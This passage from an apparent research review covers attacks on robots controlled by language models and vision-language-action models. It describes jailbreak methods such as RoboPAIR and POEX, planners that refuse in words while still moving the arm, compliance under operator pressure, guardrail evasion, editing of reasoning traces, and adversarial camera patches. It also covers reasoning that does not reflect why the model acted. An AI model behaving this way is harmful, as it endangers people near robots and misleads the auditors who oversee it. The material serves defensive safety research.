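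BadRobot uses fixed templates, and the attacker needs only the ability to send instructions. It exposes three weaknesses in the planner. An attacker can overcome the model's safety training, the model can refuse in words while still issuing the action, or it can fail to foresee the physical result of steps that sound harmless. In the second case, the conversation log would contain a refusal even though the arm moved.

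RoboPAIR is an attack that adapts to the target's replies. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) recount that it worked on a four-legged robot, a self-driving system and a wheeled robot, which then performed acts such as blocking emergency exits and secretly watching people. In their own simulations, a GPT-4o planner was able to refuse harmful requests made directly, complying with only 1.25% of them, but it complied with 92.3% of those prepared by RoboPAIR.

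POEX is designed to elicit harmful plans that a robot can execute, rather than just harmful text. It requires white-box access to an open-weight model, but not to the target. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared POEX attacks on a small open model and then used them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods on the same 300 hazardous household tasks in a simulator. With GPT-4o as the planner, the harm occurred in 47.7% of attempts on average. The rate was 32 to 55% under BadRobot's three variants, 53% under POEX and 50% under RoboPAIR.

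That average is hard to interpret by itself. GPT-4o completed only 64.8% of *safe* tasks in the same simulator, so some of the attacks probably failed because the planner could not do the task. Wang and colleagues also give no figure for the same instructions without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the harm the attacks caused. The tasks come from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark on which agents had rejected just 5 to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

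### Current models often comply without a jailbreak

More recent tests give current models plain instructions. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five harmful tasks, including stabbing a doll and putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text for step-by-step instructions. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 18 to 25% of the time, depending on the type of control.

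Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals. When text prompts described the models as robot controllers and named the objects, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples and refused to put a power bank in water in 68 of 70. Models given the same list of objects while moving the arms never refused either task. On a real robot, where the models commanded the gripper's position, they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the robot.

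Sun and colleagues read the records of the real trials to see why the models complied, and found failures in different stages:

- Most often, the model misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll.
- Some models identified the object but did not work out the consequences. None of the 174 burner runs in which a model complied mentioned pressure, explosion or fire.
- In a few runs the model understood the object and the action and went ahead anyway.

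Many refusals were also less reliable than they seemed. In 35 of the 69 cases where a model refused, before moving, to stab the doll, it did so because the doll might be a real infant. Better perception could therefore have made those models comply.

Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, found a different pattern. In Alt's eleven tasks the instruction is harmless and the danger is in the scene, such as a bacterial culture among items that the user wants in a fridge meant for chemicals. Six models faced each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, but the whole increase came from the three open-weight models:

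| Model | Unsafe in chat (%) | Unsafe in simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 80 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 | 80 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42 | 90 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. This differs from Sun and colleagues' trials, where objects were misidentified, perhaps because Alt made sure that a label, a record or the layout of the scene revealed the danger.

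GPT-6 Astra refused nothing in Grover's test but was among the most cautious models in Alt's. It even left 28% of Alt's harmless tasks unfinished in the closed-loop settings, where it controlled the robot step by step. The software around the model may explain part of the difference between the two tests. In Grover's setup, the model could stop only by declaring that it was finished or that the goal was unachievable. In Alt's, the model could stop at any point, and the robot could speak to the operator. The tasks, the arms and the type of command also differed, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

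Results can conflict on the same task. Grover cites a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out 17 of 20 attempts to stab a doll. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes the test software used in all these studies, reports that the model refused in most trials. A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs it, so an auditor should measure it on the finished robot.

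A model that refuses an unsafe instruction may still follow it if the operator insists. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it followed the original unsafe instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but gave way in another 54 after the operator insisted. Most models that gave way did so after a reassurance that contained no new information about the hazard. The two GPT models never gave way.

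### Guardrails before, during and after planning

A builder who can't retrain a closed planner can add a guardrail, which is separate software that blocks or corrects whatever it classifies as unsafe. Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails in October 2026, keeping the robot's planner fixed and adding one guardrail at a time in one of three places. "Perception" guardrails check the instruction, and sometimes the camera image, before planning starts. Planning guardrails check the finished plan, and control guardrails check each action just before the robot performs it.

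The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, averaged over five attacks. All the guardrails take only text as input. "Missed" is the share of attacks in which the guardrail never intervened.

| Guardrail | Stage | Missed (%) | Harm completed (%) | Safe tasks blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41.9 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | Perception | 40.3 | 17.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Planning | 48.3 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
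| EMBGuard | Perception | 32.1 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| EMBGuard | Planning | 40.3 | 18.2 | 26.8 |
| MADRA | Perception | 47.9 | 24.6 | 5.7 |
| RoboGuard | Planning | 92.7 | 23.7 | 3.3 |
| AgentSpec | Control | 79.9 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| RoboSafe | Control | 22.5 | 15.1 | 74.9 |

Every guardrail reduced harm. RoboSafe reduced it most, but it barely distinguishes harmful tasks from safe ones. It stepped in on 77.5% of the attacks and 74.9% of the safe tasks, or 92.8% and 91.0% with GPT-4o as the planner. Wang and colleagues attribute RoboSafe's strong defense to its position at the control stage. AgentSpec works at the same stage and was the weakest guardrail, so position can't be the whole explanation.

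Only Llama Guard and EMBGuard, both trained classifiers, were tested at two stages, so only they allow a fair comparison of positions. Moving them from the instruction to the plan hardly changed the average amount of harm but caused more false alarms. The effect on harm varied between attacks, and even against a single attack, RoboPAIR, the better position depended on the classifier. Llama Guard allowed less harm when it checked the instruction (9.7%, compared with 23.9% at the plan), while EMBGuard allowed less when it checked the plan (19.4%, compared with 31.3% at the instruction).

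These two classifiers missed more attacks in every comparison when they also received the camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking kitchen weakens the effect of the warning signs in the text.

A planning guardrail can act only once there is a plan, and a control guardrail may intervene after the robot has already carried out some of the actions. But a late check can catch dangers that no single step reveals. In *CAPSafe* (2026), several models recognised over 91% of unsafe individual actions and still wrote hazardous plans. For Gemini, 62% of the unsafe tasks involved a danger that remained after the robot had finished, such as a stove left on. Asking the models to review their own plans reduced the most severe hazards more than any other remedy.

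### RoboGuard: checking a plan against the map

RoboGuard (Ravichandran et al., 2025) is an example of a plan check. The builder first writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". While the robot runs, a separate language model receives these rules and the robot's current map, which lists objects, places and the routes between them. This model does not receive the user's prompt, so a jailbreak in the prompt can't affect it directly.

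This second model turns each rule into a constraint in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If the map contains a person, one constraint might be

$$G(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{person}_1))$$

$G$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never drive to that person. RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula,

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

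and translates the planner's proposed actions into the same language. A standard algorithm then steps through the plan and checks whether it satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. If it does, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces it with one that meets the constraints.

In simulation, RoboGuard lowered RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all its safe tasks. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state and the map succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to zero in tests of 35 harmful requests.

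The guarantee covers only the constraints as written. In one of the paper's examples, the second model reasons that the robot must leave a doorway immediately, but the constraint it writes only requires the robot to leave eventually. The algorithm would enforce that weaker constraint. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped the second model from reasoning step by step, attacks succeeded 12.8% of the time instead of 4.3%, because the constraints got worse.

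RoboGuard did much worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison than in its original tests, with 23.7% of attacks still ending in harm. The original tests used a robot that drove around and inspected things, and household tasks offer many more ways to cause damage. The figure for missed attacks is also puzzling, because stepping in on only 7.3% of attacks could not alone have lowered the harm by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the reduction to replanning, so they may not have counted a corrected plan as an intervention.

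### Where a safeguard works and where the harm began

Jailbreaks enter through the user's words, but RoboGuard stops them at the plan. Like the corrected plan in the card example, this shows only that the harm passes through the plan, in this case in a form that software can recognise.

A safeguard for one stage can also depend on another. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' trials, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no relevant constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote the constraint and blocked the collision. If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard's plan check would have had no constraint to enforce. Ravichandran and colleagues name this dependence on an accurate map as a main limitation.

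Grover's question to GPT-6 Astra could also serve as a safeguard. If asked before the first movement, it would have stopped all 15 harmful instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. The check uses the same model as the robot, so the model could evidently tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, but the control loop did not prompt it to do so. Grover tested the check only on recorded images and did not test it against jailbreaks, which might fool both the check and the robot.

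*LEASH* (2026) notes that the safety checks in existing software for language-model-controlled robots cover at most the size of each step, the boundaries of the workspace and collisions. A physical limit such as a lower maximum speed would make many accidents less severe, whether they began with a jailbreak, a misread label or a bad plan, even if the motors had worked perfectly. It would not stop an arm from putting a knife in a toy basket, because the arm can do that slowly, within its workspace and without hitting anything.

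## Whether a robot's written reasoning shows why it acted

Sun and colleagues read what models wrote during the trials and worked out from it why the models had carried out harmful instructions. Written reasoning appeals to auditors because anyone can read it without access to the model's weights. A builder who rents a planner may receive at least part of its reasoning. Some VLAs also write a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the next step, before every few movements.

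People can sometimes correct a robot by editing its written reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier vision-language-action model whose success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when researchers used human feedback to rewrite its reasoning.

Treating a robot's written reasoning as an explanation of why it acted is riskier. A robot might write that it is moving to the purple bowl because the user asked for it, when it goes to that spot whatever the user asks. The text would describe the movement correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

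### Useful, consistent and faithful reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish three properties of written reasoning. The reasoning is *functional* if the robot performs better with it, and *action-consistent* if the movement matches the text. It is *faithful* only if it reflects how the model chose the movement.

They study driving models, and divide each decision into the camera image $o$, a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$, a chosen manoeuvre $z_3$ and the planned path $a$. $R(u,v)$ is 1 if $v$ fits $u$ and 0 if it does not. The consistency of the whole trace is

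$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a)$$

so a single mismatch makes it zero. For example, a car that writes "yield to the cyclist" and then speeds up fails on the last two links.

A model can score 1 without faithful reasoning, because it may compute the path directly from the image and write matching reasoning alongside it. Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful model would always score 1, but their definition of faithfulness is very strict: the image may affect the path only through the text. A useful driving model could hardly meet this definition, because words such as "turn right" don't specify the curve of the road. The first link also penalises mistakes that the model reports faithfully. A model that mistakes a bin for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes for that reason has correctly explained why it braked, but it fails the check.

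An annotator compared the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. One version had extra training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. That version's paths were often better even when its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five links, and used its verdicts as a reward while training their own planner. The table shows results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging consistency.

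| What the extra training rewarded | Traces with all five links intact (%) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.7 | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths only | 43.4 | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 57.5 | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4 | 4.32 |

Even the most consistent planner had a broken link in almost four of every ten traces. Gemini also supplied the labels for training Pinocchio, which may favour Gemini as a planner. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the link.

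The last test used 66 scenes into which an image generator had inserted a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio planner's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its text in 18.2%, so in at least nine scenes the path responded appropriately but the text did not. Text and path both responded, with the hazard as the reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though Foutter and colleagues call it a 1.6-fold improvement.

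### Agreement is weak evidence of cause

Researchers can test whether a robot's written reasoning affects its movement by changing the text and leaving everything else the same. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared this test with checking whether the text and action agree, and the two methods ranked the models in opposite orders.

ORION, a driving model, looked better on agreement, with text that matched its changes of speed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes did much worse, with only 13% agreement at medium range from a stopped car in its lane. Alpamayo tended to slow down early, then kept writing that the car should brake when it was already crawling.

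Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the models' text. Putting a model's own text back through the same software changed nothing, so the replacement procedure did not affect the car. When they gave ORION text it had written while braking, it planned to travel a shorter distance at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order had the same result at 81.4% of steps, and a single repeated word did at 90.4%, with nearly twice the effect. ORION was therefore reacting to the text but not to its meaning. Its words and actions probably agreed because both depended on the same camera image.

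Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty street, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead left it 15 to 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. With a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text describing the road as clear, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The simulator looked unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably made the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

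Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, added a control for wording. They measured how far an edit moved the planned path, and subtracted how far a paraphrase with the same meaning moved it:

$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had almost five times the effect of changing its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 again responded to meaning, but changing the stated decision moved its path at most 19.5% as much as blanking out the cameras. That effect may not be small, because blanking out the cameras removes nearly all the information the model uses to drive. The edit with the largest effect moved the end of the path about two metres further than a paraphrase did.

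Agreement between a model's text and its path was misleading here too. AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text had named in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155. Some of Alpamayo's apparent contradictions may come from the scoring, because a path that moves slightly left on a road that bends right would still end on the right.

### Giving a misled robot the right reasoning

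Trinh and colleagues edited reasoning traces to track how a corrupted instruction harms a robot's performance. They used DeepThinkVLA, a VLA that writes a trace before each chunk of ten movements. They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks that all start from the same scene. The robot therefore needs language, not just the camera image, to determine whether it should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate.

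The main experiment went as follows:

1. Replace the name of each object in the instruction with another, so that "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box".
2. Before each chunk of movements, show the model the current image with the *original* instruction. Keep the reasoning it writes and discard its actions.
3. Show the model the same image with the *corrupted* instruction, insert the reasoning from step 2, and let the robot carry out the resulting actions.
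4. Compare the success rate with that of a robot that receives the corrupted instruction and writes its own reasoning.

The opposite test kept the instruction correct and swapped the names in the reasoning. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Corrupted | 76.5 |
| Corrupted | The model's own, based on the corrupted instruction | 11.5 |
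| Corrupted | Written for the correct instruction | 59.3 |

The correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. All ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. The reasoning therefore affected what the robot did in this setting.

Before running the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, because they expected nearly all the damage to pass through the reasoning. Success was still 38.0 points below normal.

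### Where the damage travelled

The entry point in this experiment is the instruction. From there, the wrong name can reach the action head through the reasoning or directly, because the model still has the instruction in its input when it produces the actions. Correct reasoning blocks only the path through the text. By the formula in the section on replacing a stage's output, it undoes

$$R = \frac{59.3-11.5}{97.3-11.5} \approx 56\%$$

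of the damage. It would be wrong to conclude that 56% of the damage travels through the reasoning and 44% goes around it. Corrupting the reasoning alone costs 20.8 points and corrupting the instruction alone costs 38.0, which adds up to 58.8. Corrupting both costs 85.8. The robot can often manage if either text is right, so the damage is much worse when both are wrong.

The exact sizes of the recovery and the remaining loss are somewhat uncertain. Trinh and colleagues replaced the wrong reasoning text with a correct one but did not test an empty text, so part of the recovery may come from removing the wrong text. The remaining loss may come partly from the conflict between two texts that name different objects. Inserting the text also duplicated the markers around it, and nobody measured how much that alone affects success.

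Many of the swapped names referred to objects not in the scene. In five recorded attempts at the stove task with corrupted reasoning, the robot succeeded all three times that the reasoning named an absent object. In the other two attempts, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table. The robot handled the cream cheese instead and failed the task. Five attempts are too few to prove much, but they suggest that false reasoning does more harm when the robot can act on it.

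The reasoning also matters less when the task is clear from the scene. On the three other sets of LIBERO tasks, corrupting the reasoning lowered the score by only 3.2 to 6.2 points.

Other models rely on the instruction and the written reasoning to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite a test from *TRAP* (2026) in which the instruction and the reasoning named different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task named in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the one named in the instruction in none. In InstructVLA, corrupted reasoning affected the actions less reliably.

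### A correction that hardly moved the arm

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) also edited DeepThinkVLA's reasoning, with a much less encouraging result. They distinguish *correctability*, whether software can detect and improve bad reasoning, from *actionability*, whether the improvement changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction.

Correcting a model's written reasoning changed its actions much more in one example than in another. Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. With corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop, and the average error of its best path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding the cream cheese before it had picked it up, but correcting that statement hardly changed its next chunk of movements.

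Karnik and colleagues then ran larger tests with TRUST, a separate model they built. It predicts from the image and the words written so far whether the reasoning will be correct, and steers the choice of words if it predicts an error. With TRUST, Alpamayo 1.5's share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On the 300 drives where the original model had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. A second attempt at such drives might have gone better anyway, but choosing the best of four complete traces did not reduce collisions on them. Over all 888 drives, the fall in collisions from 16.2% to 15.3% was not statistically significant.

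For DeepThinkVLA, correct statements about what the gripper was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Task success barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, over 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus. Without TRUST, when the text announced a grasp or release, the gripper moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and hardly moved the rest of the time. In some of the cases where it hardly moved, the text and the action may not conflict, since a robot can write "grasp the pot" while its arm is still moving toward the pot.

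### Do the two results on DeepThinkVLA conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Trinh and colleagues inserted reasoning that gave the robot its goal, for which it had no other correct source. Karnik and colleagues' robot had the right instruction throughout, and their corrections often concerned whether the gripper was holding something, which the model could also detect from its two cameras.

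The cream cheese example also covers only one chunk of ten movements, whereas Trinh and colleagues counted completed tasks. Small changes in each chunk could add up over a whole attempt. But Karnik and colleagues also counted completed tasks, so the choice of measure can't fully explain the difference in results.

They also replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in 100 attempts with the correct instruction in place:

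| Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86 |
| Correct | 89 |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87 |
| Wrong about which object is which | 87 |
| Wrong about which action to take | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The gripper commands did change in 19 to 27% of the edited chunks, but gibberish changed them about as often as a relevant false statement did. When the instruction was correct, the model evidently didn't need its reasoning to complete these tasks.

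One result from Trinh and colleagues is in tension with Karnik and colleagues' findings. When Trinh and colleagues combined wrong object names with a correct instruction, success fell by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by about 8 points averaged over the four sets of tasks. Karnik and colleagues' closest test showed a gain of one point, with a margin of error that extends to a loss of five. If their 100 attempts were spread evenly over the four sets, a loss of 8 points should probably have shown up. However, the edits were not identical, and only Karnik and colleagues' attempts included the visual disturbances of LIBERO-Plus. Running both kinds of edit on the same attempts would resolve the discrepancy.

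DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning seems able to determine which object the robot goes for when the instruction is wrong and the image doesn't reveal the task, but it is a poor explanation of why the gripper opened or closed.

### Making the movement follow the text

Software can check whether a robot's movements will match its written plan before the robot makes them. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, called SEAL, for a version of π0 that writes plans. After the model writes a step such as "pick up the soup", SEAL has it propose ten sequences of movements and simulates the result of each. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

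With SEAL, the robot completed 94 to 97% of familiar tasks and did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of familiar skills. Even with SEAL, it completed only 45% after a change of viewpoint and background. SEAL can't help if all ten proposals are bad or GPT-4o misjudges the image. It also tested movements in a perfect copy of the simulated world, whereas a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks at run time whether a driving model's reasoning matches its path.

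In SEAL, the plan helps cause the movement, because a different plan would lead GPT-4o to approve different movements. But SEAL checks the movement only against the plan, not against the user's request. If the card on the table had changed the plan to name the wrong bowl, SEAL would pick the movement most likely to put the block in that bowl.

Training can also make a model use its reasoning more. In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained the VLA π0.5 on two existing styles of reasoning and found that its action expert gave little weight to the text. Object lists and subtasks mostly repeated information already in the image and the instruction.

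ARC's traces instead connect the current situation to the next movement and its intended effect. They also record what to avoid and how much of the task is complete. A VLM wrote such traces for about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations. The action expert then attended to the text much more, though Puthumanaillam and colleagues caution that attention weights don't prove that the text determines the action.

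True traces alone were not enough for π0.5, whose actions hardly changed when a trace contradicted the scene. The team therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with false ones and added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; m - |\hat{a}^- - a|\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrated action, $\hat{a}^-$ is the model's action after reading a false trace, and $|\hat{a}^- - a|$ is the average difference between them. The penalty applies if this difference is smaller than the margin $m$. This trains the model to depart from the demonstrated action when the trace is false, but not necessarily to do what the false trace describes.

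On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 28.0% to 45.3%. With vague instructions it rose from 15.2% to 45.1%, and on real robots it rose by 82.2 percentage points across 28 tasks that required reasoning or many steps. Similar training also improved a WAM, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which didn't need the penalty. The reasoning therefore affects how the robot acts. But a separate VLM writes it while the robot runs, because the robot models were less reliable at writing traces than at using them. This makes the text closer to detailed commands from a planner than to the robot's own explanation of its actions.

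Stronger coupling between a model's reasoning and its actions creates a security risk. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that acts on its reasoning also acts on mistakes in it, and that ignoring the reasoning prevents this but means the reasoning can't explain the model's actions.

### What an auditor can infer

Suppose the user asks the robot to put a block in the purple bowl, but a card on the table names the green bowl. The robot writes "the note asks for the green bowl" and puts the block in the green bowl.

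An auditor who can only read the trace has good reason to suspect that the card influenced the action, because the model evidently read the card and described it as a request. But the card could also have affected the action head directly through the image, so the trace doesn't prove that the sentence the model wrote sent the arm to the green bowl. Even if the trace had never mentioned the card, the card could still have influenced the action.

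Removing the card and running the task again would show whether the card affects the robot's behavior, but not whether the written reasoning does. Even if the text and the movement both changed, the image may have affected each of them separately. Manalu and colleagues took an object that a driving model had named as important and erased it from the camera images. The model's new text no longer relied on the object, but its new path did not always follow the new text.

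An auditor who can edit the trace can leave the card in place and change only "green" to "purple". For comparison, the auditor should also make several attempts with each of four other traces: the original reinserted, a paraphrase of it, nonsense text and an empty trace.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the trace that names the purple bowl sends the block there | The meaning of the text affects the choice, and the card's influence passes at least partly through it |
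| The block goes to the green bowl whatever the text says | The card's influence reaches the action by another route |
| Nonsense changes the movement as much as "purple" does | The model reacts to the presence or form of the text rather than its meaning |
| The empty trace also sends the block to the purple bowl | The original trace was doing harm, and removing it may be enough |

Each result applies only to the situation tested. DeepThinkVLA would look faithful in a test with a wrong instruction and unfaithful in one with a wrong statement about its gripper, so the auditor should test the kind of statement the investigation relies on. Even a trace that clearly affects the movement may leave out something else that affected it.

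Editing the reasoning also requires a point in the software where the text can be replaced before the model chooses its actions. An attacker who reaches that point can redirect the robot without changing the instruction or the camera image. Trinh and colleagues note that filters on the user's instructions would not catch the edit.

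## Which parts of vision-language-action models are easiest to attack

Few VLAs write out reasoning that an attacker could edit, but nearly all have a vision encoder, a language backbone, a link between the two, and an action head. Researchers have attacked each of these parts with programs that search for the most damaging change. These attacks are much harsher than the ordinary disturbances in LIBERO-Plus. Most tests used OpenVLA (an open-weight model from 2024) or newer open models on LIBERO's simulated tasks.

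### The vision encoder

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, optimised to mislead a network, that an attacker places in view of the robot's camera. Early patches for OpenVLA were optimised to maximise the error in its actions, which required all the model's weights. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that can be made with only the image encoder's weights. This patch changes the numbers that the encoder produces for the image and disturbs their match with the words of the instruction, so the rest of the model works from a distorted description of the scene.

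The patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives failure rates, averaged over LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

| Model | No patch (%) | Random patch (%) | Optimised patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, which may be why they held up better. Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image because they could not calculate how a single patch would look from both cameras. A sticker on a real table might therefore have a different effect.

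An attacker can often get an encoder's weights without the robot builder's help, because many VLAs start from public encoders. The survey by Li and colleagues notes that builders usually leave these encoders frozen or retrain them only lightly. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker can prepare an image on an open model and use it against any system with the same encoder. A VLA with secret weights could be attacked this way, though Xu and colleagues tested only open models.

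They also tried to repair the model by retraining only OpenVLA's encoder to give nearly the same output with a patch as without one. The last column shows the share of the damage undone, calculated with the earlier formula.

| Tasks | Failure without patch (%) | Failure with patch (%) | Failure with patch and retrained encoder (%) | Damage undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 | 100 | 39.4 | 71 |
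| Object | 12.0 | 100 | 58.6 | 47 |
| Goal | 26.9 | 100 | 73.9 | 36 |
| Long | 48.1 | 100 | 91.2 | 17 |

On average, retraining only the encoder restored just under half of the lost success. It removed almost all the effect of random patches, but the robot still failed 78% of the time with an older type of patch, optimised on the whole model.

The partial recovery doesn't prove that the encoder is the faulty part, because all the information the model gets from the image passes through it. Training the backbone to ignore patches might work as well, but Xu and colleagues did not try it. The poor result on long tasks may simply reflect their length.

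### The robot's view of its own arm

The optimised patches tended to look like parts of a robot arm, although this was not a goal of the optimisation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder had become too sensitive to the arm, which appears in nearly every training image.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLA-Hijack* that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and their attack exploits this. Their patch weakens the encoder's response to the real arm and produces the response that an arm normally would. The model then plans as if its arm were where the patch is.

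They optimised the patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on eleven other models without using those models' weights.

| Models tested | Failure without patch (%) | Failure with patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, the version used to make the patch | 16.0 | 100 |
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7 | 99.9 |
| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1 | 73.6 |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3 | 21.1 |

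Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.6% on the eleven other models. Three of those are OpenVLA models trained on different tasks, so they are not a hard test of transfer. On the eight models with a different architecture, the average was 47.3%, compared with 6.7% without the patch. CronusVLA had the lowest failure rates, at 12 to 28%. It uses several successive images, which may help, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

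An ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of one OpenVLA version from 16.0% to 66.2% but had only a small effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the attack that suppresses the real arm, the patch lost most of its effect on UniVLA, so a false arm is apparently not enough while the real one is still clear. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence based on whether the camera images agree with the robot's internal readings of its position.

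Both patch studies ran in simulation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, printed an older type of patch and put it in front of a real arm controlled by π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens. The robot failed in 42.5% of trials. But versions of the model the team had trained for another experiment failed 40% of the time without any attack, so the printed patch may have had very little effect.

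### The instruction and the language backbone

A text attack adds or replaces words in the instruction to make the backbone produce the wrong actions. In 2025, Jones and colleagues adapted such an attack from chatbots to VLAs. It uses gradients to choose the words, which requires white-box access. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues compared it with two image attacks on the same models and tasks. The table shows the share of trials in which the arm stayed still throughout.

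| Attack | Input changed | OpenVLA (%) | SpatialVLA (%) | π0-fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues' attack | Text | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| FreezeVLA | Image | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |
| PGD, a standard image attack | Image | 17.0 | 20.1 | 2.5 |

The best image attack did more damage than the text attack on all three models, but on OpenVLA the standard image attack did much less. The measure also favours FreezeVLA, which is designed to freeze the robot. Jones and colleagues designed their attack to cause particular wrong actions, and this test would count those as failed attacks if the arm moved.

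Li and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's weakness to its simple action tokens. OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into 256 steps and gives each step a token, while π0-fast uses a more complex code. That could explain why the text attack failed on π0-fast. However, the models also differ in training and backbone, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

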